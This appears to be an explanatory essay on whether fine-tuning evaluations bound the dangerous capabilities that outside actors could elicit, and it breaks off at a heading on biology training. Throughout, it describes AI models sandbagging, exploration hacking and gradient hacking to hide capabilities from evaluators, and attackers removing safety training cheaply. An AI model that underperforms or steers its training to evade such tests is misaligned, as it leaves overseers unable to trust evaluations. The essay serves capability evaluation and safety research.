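# Fine-tuning evaluations as a bound on the dangerous capabilities that many actors could elicit

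## What a fine-tuning evaluation measures and what it is asked to bound

In a fine-tuning evaluation, a developer or an outside evaluator trains an AI model further on a dangerous task, or on a safe substitute for one, and then measures how well the model performs. Developers run these tests before releasing a model because someone with bad intentions might train it the same way afterward. The evaluator takes the score as an estimate of the worst case. OpenAI ran such a test on its gpt-oss models for *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and calls the method malicious fine-tuning.

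One team produces that score with a fixed budget and a deadline. After release, any number of people can work on the same model using their own training and prompting methods, and the score fails as an upper bound if even one of them gets a better result than the evaluator did. Researchers disagree about how well the score bounds the best of those later results.

### Capability, proxy tasks and elicitation

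Fine-tuning evaluations are a form of capability evaluation. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger (2023) defines a capability evaluation as a test of whether a model could do some task if it were trying to. He distinguishes this from an alignment evaluation, which tests when a model would actually try. For misuse, the capability question usually comes first because the human user supplies the intention.

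Evaluators can rarely test a dangerous act directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, gives an example: since testers cannot check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, they can instead measure how much the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. This test is a proxy task, a safe and measurable substitute for the dangerous one. Other proxies include simulated hacking exercises, open questions marked by an expert, and trials in which people attempt a difficult task with an AI system's help. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, and translates it into a score on the proxy task. If the model stays below that score, the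 developer argues that it lacks the capability and needs no special safeguards.

That argument depends on two judgements made before any training, that the proxy resembles the danger and that the threshold is in the right place. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that, for benchmarks in general, reading a score as evidence of capability presupposes some theory of what capability at the task is, even though the score looks like a direct measurement.

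A score also depends on how much effort the tester puts into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform a task as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the common techniques: prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, generating several candidate answers and keeping the best, and scaffolds, which are software that runs the model through a structured sequence of steps so that it can refine its work. The institute cites research estimating that the gains are comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

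A case from computer security shows how large the effect can be. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, in the first results on the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. The Project Naptime team then put the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. The first result therefore understated what the model could do, even without retraining, by a factor of twenty.

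### Why evaluators fine-tune instead of only prompting

All of those techniques leave the model's weights unchanged. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further. Evaluators do this in two main ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator collects tasks with good answers and adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce similar answers. Hubinger's example is a set of multiple-choice questions related to developing biological weapons. The evaluator randomly splits the questions into a training set and a test set, then trains the model on the first and scores it on the second, so that a high score cannot come from memorised answers alone.

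In reinforcement learning, the evaluator supplies tasks and a way to grade attempts. The model produces attempts, the grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. This method suits tasks that people can grade but cannot demonstrate. However, if the model never produces a good attempt, there is nothing to reward. To address this, evaluators can first use supervised training on whatever examples they have, even weak ones, and then switch to reinforcement learning.

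The most obvious reason to fine-tune a model before testing it is that released models have usually had safety training and refuse dangerous requests. A tester who only prompts such a model may mistake refusal for inability. Many developers keep a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse, which removes much of this problem with no task-specific work. But a model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Hubinger points out that a prompt puts no pressure on a model that does this, whereas training penalises every poor answer. Fine-tuning can also teach a model material that its general training covered thinly. An attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the model too, so a test without fine-tuning would miss part of what that attacker could do.

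Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) note in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that fine-tuning does not help estimate what a model gains from tools or a scaffold. An evaluator who wants the highest score therefore has to combine fine-tuning with tools and scaffolding.

Most evaluators still rely on prompting and scaffolding rather than fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had reported about their elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described various combinations of tools, scaffolds, prompt engineering and repeated attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI also mentioned helpful-only models, and OpenAI mentioned custom post-training without specifying which evaluations used it. The institute found no information about elicitation from the other five developers.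 The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, sets a higher standard. Its signatories commit to using elicitation that is at least state of the art, and the code lists fine-tuning as one of the techniques. They also commit to matching the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario.

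### When outsiders can fine-tune at all

An evaluator can work on versions of a model without safety training and can train for the dangerous capability directly, while an attacker who can only send prompts to a model on a company's servers can do neither. Barnett and Thiergart think advantages of this kind could justify trust in a misuse evaluation. This justification holds only if the attacker never gets the weights.

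The developer of an open-weight model releases its weights, so anyone can download them, run the model and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months, and a worst-case assessment of them has to include malicious fine-tuning. Barnett and Thiergart write that attackers in this situation are "on essentially the same footing as the evaluators".

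Fine-tuning can be cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI models, cites work in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of compute. Making a model better at a hard technical task is different from removing its refusals, and may cost much more.

Theft has much the same effect as release, except that fewer people end up with the weights. Barnett and Thiergart reported in 2024 that experts thought determined state actors could steal the weights of frontier models. A state would also have money and specialists for fine-tuning them.

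A third route is a paid service through which some companies have let customers fine-tune a closed model. The customer supplies the examples, and the company runs the training and hosts the result. According to the MAIAM proposal, Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. A company can withdraw a service but not released weights, and OpenAI is withdrawing its own service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the chance to start on 7 May 2026. On 2 July the company also shut out those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will lose the ability to begin new training. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

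The prospect of many independent people fine-tuning the same model therefore arises mostly when its weights are open or have leaked.

### The evaluator's result and the best result across actors

Let f be a fine-tuning recipe, which is one complete set of choices for further training. It specifies the data, the method, the settings, the length of the run and the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. Let p be a prompting scheme, which covers everything around the fixed weights when the model is used, including the instructions, any worked examples, the tools, the scaffold, the number of attempts and the rule for choosing an answer. Then S(f, p) is the model's score on the proxy task after training with f and prompting with p. "No further training" also counts as a recipe, so an ordinary prompting test is a special case.

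*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) helps explain why f and p are separate. If the evaluator is testing the bare model, a prompt or a tool result is another input to it, while fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a different model. So f determines which model the evaluator tests, and p determines how they use it.

The number of attempts is part of the prompting scheme p. Evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A pass@12 score and a pass@1 score for the same weights therefore come from different prompting schemes and are not directly comparable.

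An evaluator with four recipes and five prompting schemes has twenty pairs to score, and may not get through them all, since every recipe costs a training run. What the evaluator reports as the worst case is the highest score among the pairs it did try. What the public has reason to care about is a maximum over a different and usually much larger set:

- evaluator's result = the maximum of S(f, p) over the pairs that the evaluator tried
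- best result across actors = the maximum of S(f, p) over all the pairs that outside actors try

Suppose the danger threshold on some proxy task is 70 points and the evaluator's result is 60. The developer releases the weights, and three outsiders, working separately, reach 58, 63 and 71. The best result, 71, is over the threshold, even though the evaluator reported its own result honestly and did better than one of the three. The outsiders' average, 64, is also under the threshold. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction between the average performance of AI agents and the upper bound they can reach. It adds that eliciting frontier capabilities is costly, which is one reason evaluators try few pairs.

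The evaluator's run proved that at least one pair scores 60, so the model can reach 60, give or take the sampling error of a finite test. This is a lower bound on the model's capability, and it still holds if somebody else later fails to reach that score. But "the model cannot reach 70" is a claim about every pair, including those nobody has tried yet, so a list of failures proves it only if the list covers every pair. According to Mahran, it is widely accepted in AI evaluation that tests bound capability only from below. He writes that the usual explanation is under-elicitation, meaning that the model had the capability but the tester's prompts, scaffolds or training did not bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody has a principled method for telling whether a tester has elicited a capability as well as possible.

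The evaluator's score of 60 also doesn't guarantee anything about the outsiders, who might all be less skilled and reach only 40. The score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and taken alone it is compatible with almost any best score across actors, higher or lower. To conclude that the release is safe by its own standard, the developer needs the further claim that no outsider will beat the evaluator by 10 points or more.

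### What turns the score into an upper bound

Some researchers build that further claim into the definition. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Clymer, Redwood Research, January 2025) defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on how badly particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Clymer is describing how the result is meant to be used, so his definition does not flatly contradict Barnett and Thiergart, although it sounds as if it does. Most of his essay discusses the assumptions a developer would have to defend before using the result as a bound.

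He also distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying the model or interacting with it, for instance by fine-tuning it or building a scaffold around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper bound on what the model itself might do if something it meets in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that the test did not show. This second kind would have failed if a model sandbagged in the laboratory and then sabotaged its developer's code. The techniques overlap, and evaluators often pursue both purposes in one study.

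The problem of many outside actors mainly concerns human-bounding elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart observe that this is the easier problem in one respect, because attackers can misuse only the capabilities that humans can elicit. Sandbagging is still a concern, but a narrower one. It matters when an outsider finds a recipe that the evaluator missed and that ends the model's underperformance. If the model underperforms for the evaluator and every outsider alike, the outsiders gain nothing.

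For a score of 60 to show that no outsider will reach 70, and that the danger is therefore absent, five things have to hold:

1. Fine-tuning covers what prompting could reach. The evaluator has tried only a few prompting schemes, so its best fine-tuned score must already take in whatever a cleverer prompt, tool or scaffold could have drawn from the model.
2. The evaluator is at least as able as each outsider. Ability here includes skill, knowledge of the dangerous field, data, computing power and time.
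3. The evaluator's lead exceeds the spread among many attempts. Results vary with the recipe, and even with the random seed, so an evaluator who is better than each outsider on average may still lose to the luckiest of a large number.
4. Methods do not improve later. The evaluator works with the techniques of the release date, while people can go on working with downloaded weights for years, using training methods and scaffolds that nobody had at the time of the test.
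5. The proxy task tracks the danger. A score below 70 on the stand-in has to mean that the model would fall short on the real task as well, including when an attacker goes about it in a way that the evaluator did not think to test.

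## The view that fine-tuning reveals whatever a prompt could

Some researchers think that an evaluator who has fine-tuned a model on a task need not worry much about untried prompts. They argue that an evaluator can test a few hundred wordings, but a user may later find one that works much better. People regularly find new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its training to refuse, and odd differences between prompts can matter. Greenblatt and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, cite a finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. An evaluator who relies on prompting would therefore have to keep searching indefinitely.

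Fine-tuning can reveal an ability without a search for the prompt that would elicit it. If some unknown prompt would make a model solve a certain kind of problem, the model's weights already contain what it needs to solve it. Training on solved examples changes the weights to make solutions more likely, and this should take a much smaller change when the ability is already there than when it has to be built. After a little training, an ordinary prompt should be enough. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) applies the same idea by altering a model's weights or internal activity as an indirect test for prompts that are hard to foresee.

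In the notation of recipes and prompting schemes, let p₀ be a plain prompt that only states the task, and let f be a recipe that trains the model on that task. The view is then that

S(f, p₀) ≥ S(no further training, p) for every prompt p.

If fine-tuning reveals whatever a prompt could, an evaluator with a deadline can use one training run and one test instead of searching through every prompt that anyone might write. Clymer's essay for Redwood Research gives a rough reason to expect a little training to be enough. If a model performs well in one setting and badly in a very similar one, little information distinguishes the two, and training could close the gap by making the model treat the second setting like the first. Clymer presents this as plausible but doesn't claim to know that it happens.

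### What an evaluator has to assume

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger ranks capability tests by what an evaluator must assume to believe a low score. He considers a model that might game its tests and asks how it could game each kind.

Testers who don't train the model have to assume that it isn't gaming the test at all. A model that can tell it is being evaluated can give wrong answers, and nothing in the procedure penalises it for them. Hubinger doubts that testers can get around this by disguising the test, because some things are easier to check than to produce. His example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is a model that behaves as if it is being evaluated until it sees the factors of a particular enormous number. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers have no way to find them.

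Reinforcement learning takes away some of a model's freedom to hide a capability, because training reinforces whatever scores well. The evaluator must now assume that the model isn't exploration hacking, which means strategically avoiding high-reward actions during training so that training never reinforces them. Hubinger imagines training a model to rent cloud servers and use them to train other models. If the model can do this but never does it during the run, the algorithm has no success to reward, and the model's score stays flat, just as it would if the model lacked the ability.

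Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, explain the mechanism for GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average, so the scores don't change the weights. This can also happen even when the model isn't failing strategically. In a run of 32,000 attempts, a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries produces about 32 successes for the algorithm to reinforce. A model that succeeds once in a million tries has only about a 3% chance of producing even one.

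Supervised fine-tuning can train a model toward a good answer whether or not the model would ever have written it itself. The evaluator supplies a good answer y to a question x, and training lowers −log P(y | x), which is about 14 if the model gives y a one-in-a-million probability and zero if y is certain. If the evaluator also draws the training examples and test questions at random from the same pool, Hubinger thinks the one key assumption left is the absence of gradient hacking. Gradient hacking means that a model behaves or reasons in ways that steer how training changes its weights, so that training fails to change what the developer meant it to change.

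Hubinger expects this to be very difficult because the model would have to predict how arbitrary changes to its own thinking would affect its performance, and then rearrange its thinking to alter those effects. He makes exceptions for a model that can edit its own weights or keep a database of commitments. Otherwise, he thinks evaluators can probably trust this kind of test fully until models are well past human ability.

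The forum post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (SFT is supervised fine-tuning) offers some indirect evidence for his view from research on tamper resistance, where developers try to make a model's safety properties survive further training. One such method optimises the weights directly for resistance, with full control of the data and the training algorithm, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo it. A model resisting from the inside could affect only its own outputs and internal activity, so it should have even less success than the developers. The post includes the caveats that tamper resistance may improve and that developers usually add it after the main training, whereas a scheming model might have begun resisting earlier. One commenter worries that exploration hacking during reinforcement learning could also leave a model in a state that later supervised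 training cannot change.

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to supply good answers. Where nobody can, evaluators have to use reinforcement learning and assume there is no exploration hacking. Hubinger's compromise is to train the model on weak examples before the reinforcement learning. This helps because the examples would train the model out of holding back on tasks that people can demonstrate, so a model that held back would have to predict which tasks those are. He thinks this would often be hard, although not always.

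### Password-locked models

Ordinary models are a poor test of whether fine-tuning reveals whatever a prompt could, because researchers know of only a few cases in which prompting missed a skill by accident, and they can't tell what other skills a model has. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore hid a skill deliberately. They fine-tuned a capable model on examples that gave a strong answer when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answer when it didn't. The resulting "password-locked" model performs well with the password and imitates the weaker model without it. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password, and measured how much they had recovered against the model's performance with it.

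The researchers locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code (3,837 problems), mathematics (12,500), explaining the mistake in faulty code (3,726), and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (15,439). On the tasks with long answers, supervised training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, but MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a written one and is easier to memorise.

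Prompting did badly by comparison. Neither worked examples in the prompt nor simple jailbreaks raised the scores, and guesses at the password helped only when they were very close to it. The view predicts this, but the training results were stronger than it requires. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others, and when the researchers gave each subject its own password, demonstrations from one subject still tended to unlock the rest. So an evaluator may not need examples of every kind of problem that a hidden prompt could affect. However, demonstrations from a subject the researchers had never locked weren't very effective at unlocking the locked ones.

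When fine-tuning fell short, it was usually because of poor examples or a poor starting point. Training on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below their performance with the password, no matter how many demonstrations the researchers used. They note that this weakens the conclusions one can draw from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the code explanations, even training on good reference answers left a large gap, which closed only when the researchers trained on the strong model's own answers.

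The team tried several forms of reinforcement learning without any good demonstrations. In one, they had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the skill in coding and code explanation, provided that the weak behaviour was good enough at the start. In mathematics, the weak model was so poor that the locked model, which imitated it, failed to find good solutions. When the locked behaviour was a fixed random output, reinforcement learning recovered nothing, as expected when successes are so rare.

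These locks may have been easy to remove because fine-tuning had added them to a model that was already competent. To test this, the team trained small models, with 18 million parameters, to apply simple functions to short strings of digits. Models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that were locked afterwards, but a small number of demonstrations was still enough.

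*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) later made the exercise adversarial. One team built five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those. The researchers' commentary, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, reports that training on one demonstration from the test task brought every sandbagging model to full performance. It sometimes improved the other models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity makes sandbagging harder to detect, but it hardly matters for estimating the worst case, because an attacker gains from the improvement either way.

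### Harder locks and other keys

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) used the password design and added a second kind of model that was harder to unlock. They made it with circuit-breaking, which trains a model in a way that disrupts the internal activity behind a chosen kind of output. They tested the models on WMDP, multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, and on coding problems from APPS.

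They compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. On the multiple-choice questions, prompts that contained worked examples or the opening words of the answer recovered the skill from both kinds of model, but steering did not. On code, only fine-tuning recovered what circuit-breaking had hidden, although one version of the fine-tuning only trained the model not to refuse. They recommend fine-tuning whenever possible.

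Prompting worked on these multiple-choice models but failed on the MMLU models of Greenblatt and colleagues, who had trained theirs to resist worked examples. Greenblatt and colleagues note that such results depend on how a model was locked as well as on the method used to unlock it. A method's failure on one locked model is therefore weak evidence about the method in general.

Later work on activation steering supports this. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that accuracy in a password-locked model stays low until the relevant internal signal crosses a threshold, and then jumps. Adding a fixed vector may never push the signal past that threshold. The researchers instead set the signal to the level it has when the model answers honestly. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the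 accuracy gap, about as much as fine-tuning. It also worked on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but it recovered only 44% of the gap on a third and failed on circuit-broken models. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the researchers used the password to measure the honest level. An evaluator facing a real hidden skill would have to find another instance of honest performance to copy.

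Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) report the results hardest to reconcile with the view in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. They compared a prompt containing five worked examples with supervised fine-tuning on a small number of correct demonstrations, using the two kinds of locked model from *The Elicitation Game*. They fine-tuned either all the weights or, with a method called LoRA that uses less compute, a small set of added weights. The fine-tuning figures are averages over five runs.

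| Model and lock | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning, all weights | Fine-tuning, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base, password | 57.8% | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Mistral instruct, password | 51.4% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| Mistral base, circuit-broken | 26.8% | 58.4% | 55.2% |
| Mistral instruct, circuit-broken | 28.1% | 29.4% | 34.0% |

On the password-locked models, fine-tuning all the weights of the base model revealed much less than prompting did. An evaluator who used that recipe would have reported 28%, while a user who put five examples in a prompt would have reached 58%.

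It is unclear how much this counts against fine-tuning done well, because these runs were baselines for the researchers' own method and most of them varied widely from one to the next. The demonstrations also came from MMLU, whereas Hofstätter and colleagues had hidden the skill on WMDP, and this mismatch may have lowered the fine-tuned models' scores. But the mismatch can't fully explain the result. In a separate experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to underperform on MMLU, so the demonstrations matched the test. Prompting still beat full fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B by 73% to 64%, though fine-tuning won on the other three models. Fine-tuning evidently reveals as much as prompting with some recipes and not with others, so an evaluator who has fine-tuned still has to try ordinary prompts.

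### When good examples are missing

Greenblatt and colleagues found reinforcement learning less reliable than good demonstrations, but they had not built their models to resist it. Jang and colleagues built one that did, by training a 14-billion-parameter model to underperform in certain contexts. In one experiment, the model answered biosecurity questions using a mock search tool, a set-up that imitated OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning improved the ordinary version of the model, but the resistant version got worse in the contexts that marked an evaluation, even though the training rewarded correct answers.

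Supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly undid the resistance. On the biosecurity questions, it took ten training steps. On a coding benchmark, the resistant model passed about 20% of the test cases, against 65% for the original. Undoing the resistance there took about a hundred steps even for the most resistant version, with examples that the researchers had taken from a smaller model and filtered for quality. This closely fits Hubinger's ranking. An evaluator who relied on reinforcement learning alone would have reported the skill as missing, while an outsider with a set of good examples could have restored it in about a hundred steps.

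Jang and colleagues had to train this resistance into their models, but they also found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they have enough information about their training. By their account, such models are held back by a weak tendency to act on this reasoning.

Good examples are often scarce. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd et al., 2026) tests what happens with mediocre ones. Ryd and colleagues trained models to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to restore performance under weak supervision. According to the summary from MATS, a research fellowship programme, supervised training alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. Reinforcement learning alone almost always produced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high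 score without getting better at the task.

Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning worked much better, recovering 88% to 99% of full performance even with a very weak supervisor, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. The supervised stage broke up the fixed pattern of wrong answers, so the second stage had real attempts to reward. Hubinger had proposed this compromise three years earlier. However, models that can tell training from deployment can perform well during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards.

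### Clymer's more ordinary objections

Gradient hacking is an exotic way for supervised fine-tuning to fail. Clymer is more worried about what he calls "more boring failures", most of which can happen without scheming.

Human demonstrations may be worse than the model's own best strategy, because AI agents often don't work the way people do. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, the agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did. A model that learned to imitate people might give up an approach that suited it better. Clymer replies that people can spend a week demonstrating something the model does in five minutes, and that reinforcement learning can search for strategies no human would suggest. He concedes that for some tasks the space of strategies is too large to search. The evidence from locked models supports the objection here, since weak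 demonstrations held scores down however many the researchers added.

Evaluators may also have too little training data, because demonstrations are expensive. Clymer answers that "do not sandbag" is a simple lesson and should take few examples, just as very few are enough to stop a model refusing. The single-demonstration results support him for long answers, but MMLU needed hundreds of demonstrations, so his argument is weaker there. It also doesn't address rare failures. If a model underperforms on one task in a thousand, correcting that failure barely changes the average loss, so training may not correct it, even though that task could be the dangerous one.

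Training and test tasks may also differ, and Hubinger's confidence depends on their being alike. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model holds back only on colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the model is never trained on it. Long written answers raise a subtler version of the problem. In training the model sees text that a human wrote, while in the test it continues its own. A model that can tell the two apart could imitate well in training and underperform in the test.

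In response, developers can splice human passages irregularly into the model's own output, so that the model cannot predict which kind of text comes next. They can also watch for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it writes them. Or they can switch to reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own text but brings back the risk of exploration hacking. The mismatch creates a further problem for misuse, because an attacker trains on the task he cares about. His training can therefore match his use of the model even where the evaluator's training did not match the test.

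### Recovering a skill and building one

All of these experiments depend on artificial locks. Clymer points out that developers designed every test model to underperform, and that a model that came to underperform on its own might do so by a different mechanism. He thinks a few varied examples would largely settle this worry. Greenblatt and colleagues add that they trained the strong behaviour into their models directly, which may have made it easier to elicit than a natural hidden skill. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that success on test models whose skills are easy to elicit tells us little about more capable models, and their own test model partly withstands training.

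Even if the locks were perfectly realistic, these experiments would not show how much further better fine-tuning could raise a model's performance. In each experiment, the researchers could use the password to measure the performance that fine-tuning was meant to recover. Suppose a locked model solves half of a set of problems with its password, and fine-tuning on a few demonstrations lets it solve half without the password. The experiment counts that as complete recovery. Another team with a hundred thousand good examples might train the same model to solve 65%, and nothing in the experiment would have predicted that. The inequality only compares a fine-tuned model with an untuned one given a better prompt, but an outsider who has the weights could also use a better fine-tuning method.

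Greenblatt and colleagues define a capability that a model already possesses as one that some reasonable prompt could bring out, which excludes whatever fine-tuning could add. They warn that password-locked models may provide little evidence about the harm a model could do after further training, and that very large fine-tuning runs can teach skills the model never had. In a small example from one of their own tasks, the strong model used for code explanations had been trained with a form of reinforcement learning, and supervised training of the same base model on good reference answers never reached its level.

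## The view that a bound holds only against a described attacker

Evaluators who can't claim to have found the best possible fine-tuning recipe may still be able to defend a narrower claim. If they can describe the people likely to misuse a model, they only need to get a better result than those people would. For example, a developer worried about a lone extremist doesn't need to know what a national laboratory could train the model to do. On this view, saying that the model cannot reach 70 means that nobody who fits the description will get it to 70.

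Google DeepMind defines elicitation in terms of an attacker. According to Shah and colleagues, the aim is to find the score a model would probably reach with an amount of fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". They admit that there is no clear point at which a developer should stop, because there will always be some further way to improve the model at the task. A developer could be cautious and put in more quality-weighted effort than the attacker would, but they think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. They leave the right amount as an open question.

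However, the option they reject is the one that would produce a bound. If an evaluator and an attacker are evenly matched, each has about an even chance of getting the higher score, so comparable effort gives a fair estimate of what the attacker could do, but the attacker may well exceed it. To get a bound, the evaluator must be clearly ahead of the attacker, or the score must be so far below the danger threshold that a somewhat better attacker would still miss it. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, suggests that developers demonstrate a comfortable margin. A company that keeps its weights private can accept an estimate because it can add safeguards if a new technique shows that its test fell short, but a company that publishes its weights needs a bound.

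### Comparing labour and skill

In his essay for Redwood Research, Clymer explains how a developer could argue that its evaluators are ahead of the people it doesn't trust. The developer replaces those people with a "bounding adversary", a red team at least as dangerous as they are. Clymer's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors. He writes that they outnumber the likely combined pool of lone-wolf terrorists and that each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors can't get a dangerous result out of the model, the terrorists probably can't either. Clymer counts the whole pool of terrorists rather than one typical member, so his comparison already makes some allowance for several attackers.

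He doesn't think the same team could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which is much larger and keeps finding better ways to fine-tune and scaffold models. But he argues that the contractors can still keep their lead over the terrorists, because when researchers publish a better method, the contractors can read about it just as easily.

This reply works only if the contractors repeat their tests. Clymer limits his argument to "stationary deployments", in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and proposes that developers repeat their evaluations as methods improve. He also requires that the AI software stay secure on the developer's servers, so that the developer can respond to a worse result. With open weights, a repeated test can only show that the old bound has failed.

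### How developers describe attackers

A bound against a described attacker is only as definite as the description, and many descriptions are vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve AI developers as of April 2026. It covers two areas, offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of the most specific descriptions came from the coding company Magic, which described a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of compute. Other policies referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in either area.

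Zhang points out that evaluators cannot settle basic design questions if the attacker is described vaguely. For example, whether they should report pass@5 or pass@100 depends on how long the attacker can keep trying and how much each attempt costs. He proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before they test: technical sophistication, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

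Two plausible attackers can have very different resources. Zhang cites a RAND Corporation scheme that sorts people who might steal model weights into five levels. A second-level attacker is one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks and up to $10,000 to spend. Magic's undergraduate has a hundred times that budget. The choice of attacker can also determine an evaluation's conclusion. In February 2026, as Zhang reports, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluations it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

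Even a policy that ties its testing to attackers may not specify what resources they have. Microsoft's policy calls for the resources spent on elicitation to be extrapolated to those available to the relevant actors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives that passage 75% for matching elicitation to attackers' efforts. Its assessors wanted to know what resources Microsoft assumed attackers had and how much compute went into fine-tuning.

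Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to specify which attackers they have in mind, but Zhang found that major ones such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not disclosed this.

### The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study

OpenAI described an attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, its study of what someone could do with gpt-oss-120b. It published the study on 5 August 2025, the same day it released the weights of that model and a smaller companion.

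The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data in a dangerous field, and a seven-figure budget in US dollars for computing. They assumed this attacker could train gpt-oss much further but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. That limit is reasonable, since anyone who could build such a model would gain little from the release of gpt-oss.

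It depends more on expertise than on money, though. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run for the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, that would come to $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum, before the cost of staff, data and failed experiments.

To outdo this attacker, the researchers used the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Assembling their biology data also took expertise, probably more than a novice would have. But a model crosses OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The study therefore involves both a skilled team that fine-tunes the model and a novice who might use the result.

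The researchers first removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero. With mild tuning of the settings, the model kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The researchers then trained separate versions for biology and for hacking.

### Training for biology

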